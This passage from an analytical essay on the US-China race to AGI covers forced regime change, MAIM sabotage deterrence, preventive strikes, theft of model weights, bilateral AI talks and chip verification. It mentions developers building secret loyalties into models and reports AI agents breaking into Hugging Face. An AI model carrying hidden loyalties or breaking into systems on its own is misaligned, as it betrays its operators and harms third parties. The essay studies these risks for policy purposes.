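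One participant also thinks the choice is usually between China building AGI six to 12 months after the United States and building it three to six months after, and doubts that anyone faces a choice between an American AGI and a Chinese one. Even someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be far worse may therefore gain little from a policy that adds three months to the American lead, especially if the policy makes both countries less careful.

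### Removing leaders and replacing governments

Much of the research on foreign-imposed regime change counts an attempt as a success if the leader falls. Downes and Jonathan Monten define such regime change as the forced removal of the effective leader of a state that remains formally sovereign, according to a review by the scholarly network H-Diplo/ISSF. The capture of Maduro would qualify, although most of his government stayed. Ending Chinese Communist Party rule would be much harder than removing a leader, so a success rate like O'Rourke's 39% is probably too high for it.

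In October 2025, when Washington was threatening Maduro, Downes and O'Rourke compared the available methods in *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela*. The record in the table comes from their work, and the last column lists what a large lead in AI might change.

| Method | Record | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting armed dissidents | Toppled the government in about 10% of American covert attempts | Little in China, which has almost no armed dissidents |
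| Backing a coup | More successful, as in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954 | AI could find and persuade plotters, but also expose them |
| Threatening an invasion | Worked only against tiny or nearly defenceless states | A very large lead could make a great power nearly defenceless |
| Air strikes alone | Had never removed a leader for the United States | Better at finding leaders, no better at replacing them |
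| Invasion | Worked quickly in Grenada and Panama, led to insurgency in Iraq | Robots could supply the missing soldiers |

A few months later, air strikes on Iran killed the supreme leader on the first day of the war but did not bring down the Islamic Republic. His son Mojtaba formally succeeded him but has not appeared in public, and six men from the national security council now dominate decisions, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader*. A Stimson Center analysis argues that people tend to unite against a foreign attacker, even when they hate their own rulers. The Chinese Communist Party has about 100 million members and a committee at every level of government, so it could probably replace dead leaders at least as well as Iran did.

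More violence often follows the removal of a leader. Downes finds that a third of the world's forced regime changes led to civil war in the target country within ten years, according to Al Majalla. Downes and O'Rourke report that force later removed nearly half of the leaders whom outsiders had installed. Many of these countries were already unstable, so the intervention did not cause all the violence. Another H-Diplo/ISSF review questions the statistics behind Downes and O'Rourke's related claim that regime change does not improve relations between the countries involved. One explanation for the insecurity of imposed leaders is that they have to satisfy both a foreign government and their own people, and when the two want different things, they lose the support of one or the other.

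West Germany and Japan are the famous exceptions, where regime change imposed from outside led to democracy. Downes and his colleagues find that regime change is most likely to produce a democracy in a country that is well off and fairly homogeneous and has been democratic before. China is fairly homogeneous and much richer than it was, but has almost no experience of democracy outside Taiwan and Hong Kong. These findings don't cover forcing a dictatorship on an old and wealthy democracy. The closest precedents are the governments that Germany controlled in occupied Europe, such as Vidkun Quisling's in Norway, which collapsed when the German army lost.

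An occupation would be unprecedented in scale. A common rule of thumb, from RAND researcher James Quinlivan, is that an unsettled country needs about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 people.

| Country to occupy | Population | Forces needed | Active forces of the occupier |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1.4 billion | 28 million | 1.3 million (United States) |
| United States | 340 million | 6.8 million | 2 million (China) |

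In 2003 the United States and its allies had roughly six soldiers for every 1,000 Iraqis, and lost control of much of the country. The winner of the AI race could use robots to make up for a shortage of soldiers if it built enough of them. If the United States built a million robots a month, it would need more than two years to build an occupation force for China. That force would also need to understand Chinese society well enough to tell insurgents from angry civilians.

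Most occupiers use the old government's officials so that they need fewer troops. The Americans did this in Japan, where they kept the emperor and most of the civil service. In Iraq they disbanded the army and dismissed senior members of the ruling party, and many of those people joined the insurgency. Nearly everyone who knows how to run a Chinese province belongs to the Communist Party. An American-backed government would have to employ many of them, so it would only partly replace the old government.

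AI could help a new government with some of this by restoring electricity and hospitals, catching corrupt officials, and making people richer, which might win some of them over. They would still remember who had put the government in power. With enough surveillance and robotic police, though, a government might stay in power without public acceptance, in which case the record of imposed leaders would understate its chances. This possibility helps China more than the United States, because a victorious China could keep a puppet in Washington by methods the Party already uses at home. If the United States used those methods in Beijing, it would be replacing one police state with another.

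### AI as a protection for the government in power

A government under attack could use the same tools to stay in power. China has built the world's largest AI-based public surveillance system, according to *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025). Cameras, phones and other sources send data to command centres, where AI sorts it for the police. Language models are beginning to take over directing officers, and Weber expects robots that now assist the police to start arresting dissidents themselves. The Party is also planning a national command centre and wants a system that needs very few people, because the present one is expensive and corrupt.

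Fewer people also means fewer chances for disobedience. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's best armies, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. Other units obeyed and the Party survived, but revolutions often succeed because soldiers refuse to shoot. The robotic police that Aschenbrenner describes would not refuse. It would therefore get harder each year for a foreign power to start an uprising or a coup in China, whether or not that power was ahead in AI.

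Weber doubts that the system will ever be complete, because Chinese people remain inventive and unpredictable, especially when officials make serious mistakes that cause hardship. In November 2022 crowds in many cities protested against Covid lockdowns despite the cameras. Police later used phone data to track down some of the protesters. The protests led the government to drop the policy within weeks, but they never endangered the Party's rule.

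A bigger weakness is that the system protects whoever controls it. A national command centre that directs robotic police would be an excellent target for a state with much better AI, which could disable the Party's surveillance or turn the Party's own police against it. The surveillance that protected Xi from his citizens would then have made the country easier for a foreign state to seize. China could reduce the danger by keeping the system in separate pieces under human command, but it would then need more officers who might disobey. The United States has less to seize because it has thousands of separate police forces.

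A state with superintelligent AI would probably succeed in removing its rival's top leaders if it tried after disarming the rival and kept control of its own AI. A new system of government seems to have at most an even chance of lasting. The chance would be higher if the winner were prepared to rule through AI police for as long as necessary, and lower if it wanted a government that could survive without them. If the US only partly succeeded in China, the most likely result would be a new leader from within the Party who does what Washington wants, as Rodríguez has in Venezuela.

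## What the side that is behind would do: attack, theft or agreement

An overthrow would take time, and the threatened government would probably see some of it coming. It could attack its rival's AI project, steal the AI or negotiate. Theft is the most tempting choice, because it takes few resources and lets the government catch up without starting a war. A missile strike on a data centre is much less likely, unless the government is already convinced that its rival is about to overthrow it. The two governments have talked about AI since 2023, but have agreed on little beyond human control of weapons and warnings about accidents.

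### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the best-known account of how a government might attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI and is now chief AI officer at Meta, one of the companies the strategy might restrain.

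Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that neither country could finish a bid for superintelligence, because the other would sabotage it first. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The rival is in danger whether or not the leader keeps control of its AI, since an uncontrolled AI may kill everyone and a controlled one would let the leader dominate the rival. The rival therefore has reason to stop the project without knowing which would happen, and a leader that understands this has little reason to try. Hendrycks and his co-authors think MAIM already describes the relationship between the AI powers, and that it needs no treaty as long as both governments recognise it.

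The rival would have a range of methods, which they arrange as a ladder:

| Rung | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages and hacking its employees' phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing the model, quietly spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, deleting code |
| Strikes | Physical attacks on data centres or power plants |
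| Wider hostilities | Attacks on many data centres at once, or threats to targets unrelated to AI |

The leader could try to protect its data centres by burying them. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies or hackers could still get in. They want both countries to agree not to bury data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. They also want large data centres built far from cities, a shared understanding of the escalation ladder, and better cyberweapons, so that nobody needs to use missiles.

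*Superintelligence Strategy* argues mainly against the proposal for an American Manhattan Project to build AGI. It says that satellites would easily find the project's desert compound, and that many of the best researchers for it would be Chinese nationals. It also argues that China would be unlikely to let the US finish the project and then accept American orders.

### Whether the threat of sabotage would hold

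Nuclear deterrence has an unmistakable trigger, a nuclear explosion, but AI research has nothing as clear. The nearest thing in MAIM is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that works at 100 times human speed. Even if progress sped up only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

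A company might hand its research over to AI gradually, though, so the recursion would have no obvious starting date. A government that acted early would be attacking a company for doing what all its competitors do, but waiting would let the company get much further ahead. If research ran at ten times the normal speed, the company would make 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace during three months of deliberation in Beijing.

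It is also hard to see what a rival is doing, as Jason Ross Arnold argued in a 2025 article, "Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem". Satellite photographs can show a data centre, but not whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that spying on AI companies is easy, since one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would give access to most of them. They also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade governments to accept inspections, because inspections would let them show that their data centres are harmless. Inspections would help a great deal, but only if the threat is credible before they start.

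Sabotage might also achieve too little. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage of AI probably wouldn't work. A developer keeps copies of its models and can repeat a spoiled training run, so an attack delays the project but does not end it. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and Chinese sabotage sets it back eight months. China is now two months ahead, and the United States has the same reason to sabotage China. If MAIM were stable, this would continue until both governments gave up; otherwise, somebody would eventually misjudge an attack and start a war.

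Deterrence by sabotage is stable only if each country can get into the other's computers. A country with a large lead in AI could use it to find and repair flaws in its own networks, as Firefox's developers did for their browser with Claude Mythos Preview, while still breaking into its rival's. Sabotage would then deter less as the gap between the countries widened, even though the weaker country would need it more.

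It is also doubtful that the leader would believe the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues want each country's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, but they favour attacks that the victim may mistake for ordinary failures, since training runs often go wrong anyway. Sabotage doesn't deter a developer that never learns of it, and a developer whose training run fails by chance may blame China.

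An open strike would be unmistakable but far more dangerous than hacking. China would probably have to fire long-range missiles at the American mainland, and American commanders could not tell whether the warheads were nuclear. Hendrycks and his co-authors think strikes are probably unnecessary. If they are right, the deterrent depends mainly on hacking, and neither government can show that its hacking would work unless it reveals the method.

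MAIM is convincing as a prediction that the weaker country would try to interfere, but much less so as a way to keep the peace. Mutual assured destruction requires a leader to retaliate, while MAIM requires a leader to attack first, against research that might turn out to be harmless. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, does not recommend a standoff lasting decades, and suggests that it could give both governments a reason to accept inspections.

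### When governments attack first

In a preventive attack, a state strikes a rival that is not about to attack, to stop it from gaining a future advantage. States have usually made such attacks on weak countries. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007, and neither country had nuclear weapons. An attack can also backfire. Iraq responded to the Osirak bombing with a larger and more secret nuclear programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War.

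The closest precedent is from the early 1960s, when, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about action against it, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack. China tested its first bomb a month later.

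One American official who studied the question concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. American intelligence expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium, so bombing the suspected plutonium plant would probably not have prevented the test. In 1969 the Soviet Union also considered attacking China's nuclear sites, and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react, but neither country attacked.

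China was much weaker than the United States in 1964, had no nuclear weapons and was on bad terms with its only powerful ally. If American leaders held back from attacking China then, Chinese leaders have far more reason not to attack the United States now. But American leaders expected to live with a Chinese bomb, and a government that expected a rival's AI to end its rule might accept much greater risks.

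A simple model shows how much greater. Let w be the chance that a government falls if it waits, s the chance that an attack ends the danger, and r the chance that the war caused by the attack brings the government down. If it attacks, its chance of falling is r + (1 − r)(1 − s)w. Attacking is safer than waiting if

r < sw / (1 − w + sw).

The table gives the highest risk r at which an attack still makes sense for a government that cares only about its survival.

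| Chance of overthrow if it waits | Attack has a 20% chance of working | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 20% | 5% | 11% | 18% |
| 50% | 17% | 33% | 47% |

If a Chinese leader thought there was a 5% chance that the United States would overthrow his government, he would be foolish to bomb American data centres, because the risk of a ruinous war would surely be greater than 5%. If he thought the chance was 50%, he might reasonably consider an attack. The model probably overstates the appeal of attacking, because a failed attack would give the United States a new reason to remove him.

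A leader may estimate w mostly from what the other government's leaders say. The chance that the US would overthrow China's government is probably much lower than 50%, but Trump's remark that "whoever wins SI wins" gives Xi little reason to think so.

The country ahead could also attack if its rival began to catch up. CNAS's August 2026 report advises Washington to run a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, even though Stokes, who wrote the report, doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance. The exercise would not commit Washington to an attack, and officials might learn from it how little they would know when they had to choose. But if Chinese intelligence learned of the exercise, Beijing could easily mistake it for a plan.

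### Stealing the model

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in less than five hours, though its owner might have spent years and billions of dollars developing it.

A country that steals a model's weights can run the model, remove its safeguards, retrain it and use it for research. It therefore gains much more than it would from distillation, which copies only part of what a model can do. But it does not get the developer's methods, unfinished next model or chips. If the United States has five times as much computing power as China, and both countries use the same share of their computing power to run the same AGI, China can run a fifth as many copies.

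The stolen AGI might still be enough for China to prevent the overthrow of its government. Even if China could run only a fifth as many copies as the United States, they could search Chinese military networks for flaws and plan better ways to hide missiles, which would help preserve China's second-strike capability. Theft may therefore protect the weaker country better than sabotage does.

Theft also has dangers that sabotage lacks. If the AI is unsafe, two countries now have it instead of one, and the leader has lost the time it hoped to spend on making it safe. The thief also has reason to distrust the stolen model. Davidson and colleagues warn that a developer can build a secret loyalty into a model, and a government that expected a theft might do this. If a Chinese general connected a stolen American model to his command network, he could be giving the United States access to it.

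The best-known public cases fall far short of the theft of an AGI:

- Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. An American jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.
- In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual and did not tell the FBI.
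- The weights of Meta's first Llama model spread across the internet within about a week in 2023, after Meta had shared them with approved researchers.

None of these cases shows a state stealing the weights of a leading model. That is weak evidence that no state has done so, because a competent thief leaves few traces and the victim might not report the theft. A government would also try much harder to steal an AGI than to steal a chatbot that its own companies could match in six months.

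If Washington follows CNAS's advice and prepares to steal a Chinese AGI, it should assume that Beijing has also considered stealing an American one. Any estimate of how long a lead would last then depends partly on how well a company protects its files, since a theft could suddenly end a lead of a year.

To steal an AGI model in time, a state has to recruit insiders and break into networks years before the model exists. Its rival cannot tell whether these spies and hackers intend to copy a model or sabotage it, because the same access allows both. If American investigators found Chinese spies in an AI laboratory just before an intelligence explosion, they might assume the spies were planning sabotage.

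### The talks from Woodside to Shenzhen

Negotiation is the only one of the three that both governments have tried in public.

| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Joe Biden and Xi in Woodside, California | Agreement to hold government talks on the risks of AI |
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | An exchange of views, with no joint statement |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons |
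| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Officials told to set up a channel for further talks |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | A spoken understanding on military AI, and a promise of "joint guardrails" |

In Geneva the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two governments did not meet in that format again under Biden. Tarun Chhabra, who co-led the American delegation, later asked the Senate on Anthropic's behalf for tighter chip controls.

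Talks resumed in September 2026 alongside trade negotiations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls this the first AI dialogue between the two countries, but they had already held one in Geneva more than two years earlier. Each new US president seems to restart the talks with little to build on.

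The governments then published slightly different accounts of what Trump and Xi had agreed in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which promise to discuss the "risks and benefits" of the technology and to set up a channel for incidents. The Chinese text still calls the technology AI, although the White House had said the two leaders agreed on Trump's term for it.

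Trump strongly suggested that he would not give up the American lead. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters after the summit, according to CBS News. He put the lead at a year or more, although tests suggest a lead of four to eight months for most of 2026.

The Shenzhen understanding on human control of military decisions, as Bessent described it, would cover many more decisions than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons. But *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech news site volny.centrum.cz, points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions only keeping AI under human control and preventing risks, and no limits on military systems. Nobody has said whether a commander would have to approve each attack or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*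 says that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, because the technology might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of the guardrails or of when the two governments would negotiate them. The announcement was still a real change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win. It came in the same week as new American limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

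### What China asks for

In September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, though China would also keep talking to Washington directly (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two countries were both able and obliged to keep AI under human control, and should discuss global rules and standards (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Xi again asked for closer coordination on safety (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

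The country that is behind has an interest in rules that bind the country ahead, so these statements do not prove that Beijing fears AI. Trump has complained that others "want to stop our progress". But Xi could want to slow the Americans down and also fear losing control of AI, and an agreement would help with both. A better test of China's sincerity would be whether it let foreigners inspect its data centres.

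### What the incident channel covers

The channel agreed in Washington is supposed to let each government warn the other about serious incidents. No public list says what counts as one. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* asked specialists what it might include:

- Paul Triolo, the consultant who follows China's chip industry, suggested an AI agent that breaks into websites or other systems in either country by itself.
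- Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thought news of an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

The first kind of incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If similar agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for an American attack. A prompt, honest warning could prevent a war, and that alone justifies the channel.

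The channel will work only if the governments themselves learn of incidents. Triolo told VOA that each government would first need to require its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

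Bessent wants the wider dialogue to go somewhat further. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Better testing in both countries would reduce the risk of losing control of AI. It would do much less to reduce the fear of being overthrown, because Xi would still have to worry about a well-tested AI that obeys an American president.

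The published terms don't require either government to reveal how close it is to AGI, limit its research or leave the other's nuclear forces alone. The channel is for accidents, and a government would not use it to report that it was planning an overthrow or had just stolen its rival's best model.

### How two rivals could check an agreement

An agreement to limit AI would need a way for each side to check that the other was keeping it. Chips are the easiest thing to check. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of them, only a few companies can make the best ones, and the data centres that hold them use a great deal of electricity. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, released a plan for an agreement, *AI 2040: Plan A*, that calls for locating and inspecting chips.

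One way to locate a chip is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a code that no other chip can produce. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If the round trip takes four thousandths of a second, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow the location further.

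Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing without learning commercial or military secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having an AI examine the code and commands at the data centre and report only whether the developer was building a forbidden model. Unlike a human inspector, who would remember what he saw, the AI could be deleted afterwards. But both governments would first have to trust the AI, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

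China may resist even the first step. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that the company's H20 chips could be tracked or shut down remotely, which Nvidia denied. Timing would not work on Huawei's chips unless Beijing agreed to build it in. China also has smuggled chips whose location the United States doesn't know.

Hidden chips would not matter much at first. If an agreement covered 95% of a country's computing power, a secret project could use the other 5%, and a training run that would take three months on all of it would take five years. But developers keep finding ways to train models with less computation. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. After two years, the secret project would need only an eighth as much computation, and its run would take less than eight months.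 This is the most serious objection to any agreement that relies on counting chips. To last more than a few years, the agreement would have to tighten its limits each year or also restrict research on training methods, which is much harder to detect.

An agreement only has to expose cheating early enough for the other country to respond. If a secret project needed a year to reach superintelligence and inspectors found it after four months, the other government would have eight months to restart its own work or sabotage the project. Hendrycks and colleagues think treaties will fail without the threat of sabotage. Sabotage may therefore be more useful as a punishment for breaking an agreement than as a substitute for one.

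### Making a promise not to overthrow

Promises by each government to leave the other in power might not replace limits on AI, because the leading state would have to keep its promise later, when it was stronger. James Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that AI will end nuclear deterrence, described this problem in 1995. A state may fight now because a rival that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use that strength against it later.

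Past promises give Chinese leaders little reassurance. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003 in return for better relations with the West, but NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him in 2011. Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders in 1994, when Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, but it invaded in 2014.

Cuba is a more encouraging case. During the 1962 missile crisis, Kennedy offered not to invade the island if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. The offer came with conditions that Cuba never accepted, and the CIA went on plotting against Fidel Castro, but the United States has not invaded in more than 60 years. For much of that time, breaking the promise would have risked a crisis with Moscow, and Cuba was not worth that risk. The Soviet Union no longer exists, and Trump said in November that he would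 consider using force in Cuba.

A promise is most believable when the country receiving it can still defend itself. The United States and China could agree not to build weapons whose main use would be to disarm the other, such as a very large missile shield, and not to hack nuclear command networks. China would not have to trust American intentions as long as it could check that its own missiles would still work. The ABM Treaty did something similar for the Soviet Union, though the United States withdrew from it in 2002 after giving six months' notice. That is long enough to disperse missiles, but it may be too short to catch up with a superintelligence.

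The leader could also give its rival access to some of its AI. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal shares only the peaceful benefits, which would make China richer but no safer. Access to AI good enough to defend its networks would make China safer, but it would also reduce the American lead, and Trump has ruled out sharing.

Either measure would have to come early, because once one country can disarm the other, the weaker one can no longer enforce a promise. But the leader has the least reason to accept limits while it still hopes to win outright, so the best time for an assurance may be while both governments are unsure who will be ahead.

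So far the presidents have relied on their personal relationship. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would "never have a problem" while the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump has two years left in office and cannot bind the next president. A treaty ratified by the Senate would be harder to abandon, but the United States withdrew from one, the ABM Treaty, in 2002. China has no independent court or opposition party to hold Xi to his word, so Americans would have to depend even more on keeping their own deterrent.

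An imperfect assurance could still reduce the danger of war. Suppose Chinese leaders think an attack on American AI has a 50% chance of working, and that they have a 50% chance of being overthrown if they don't attack. Attacking would then make sense only if they thought the risk of it leading to ruin was below 33%. If an assurance lowered their estimate of the chance of being overthrown to 20%, attacking would make sense only if that risk was below 11%.
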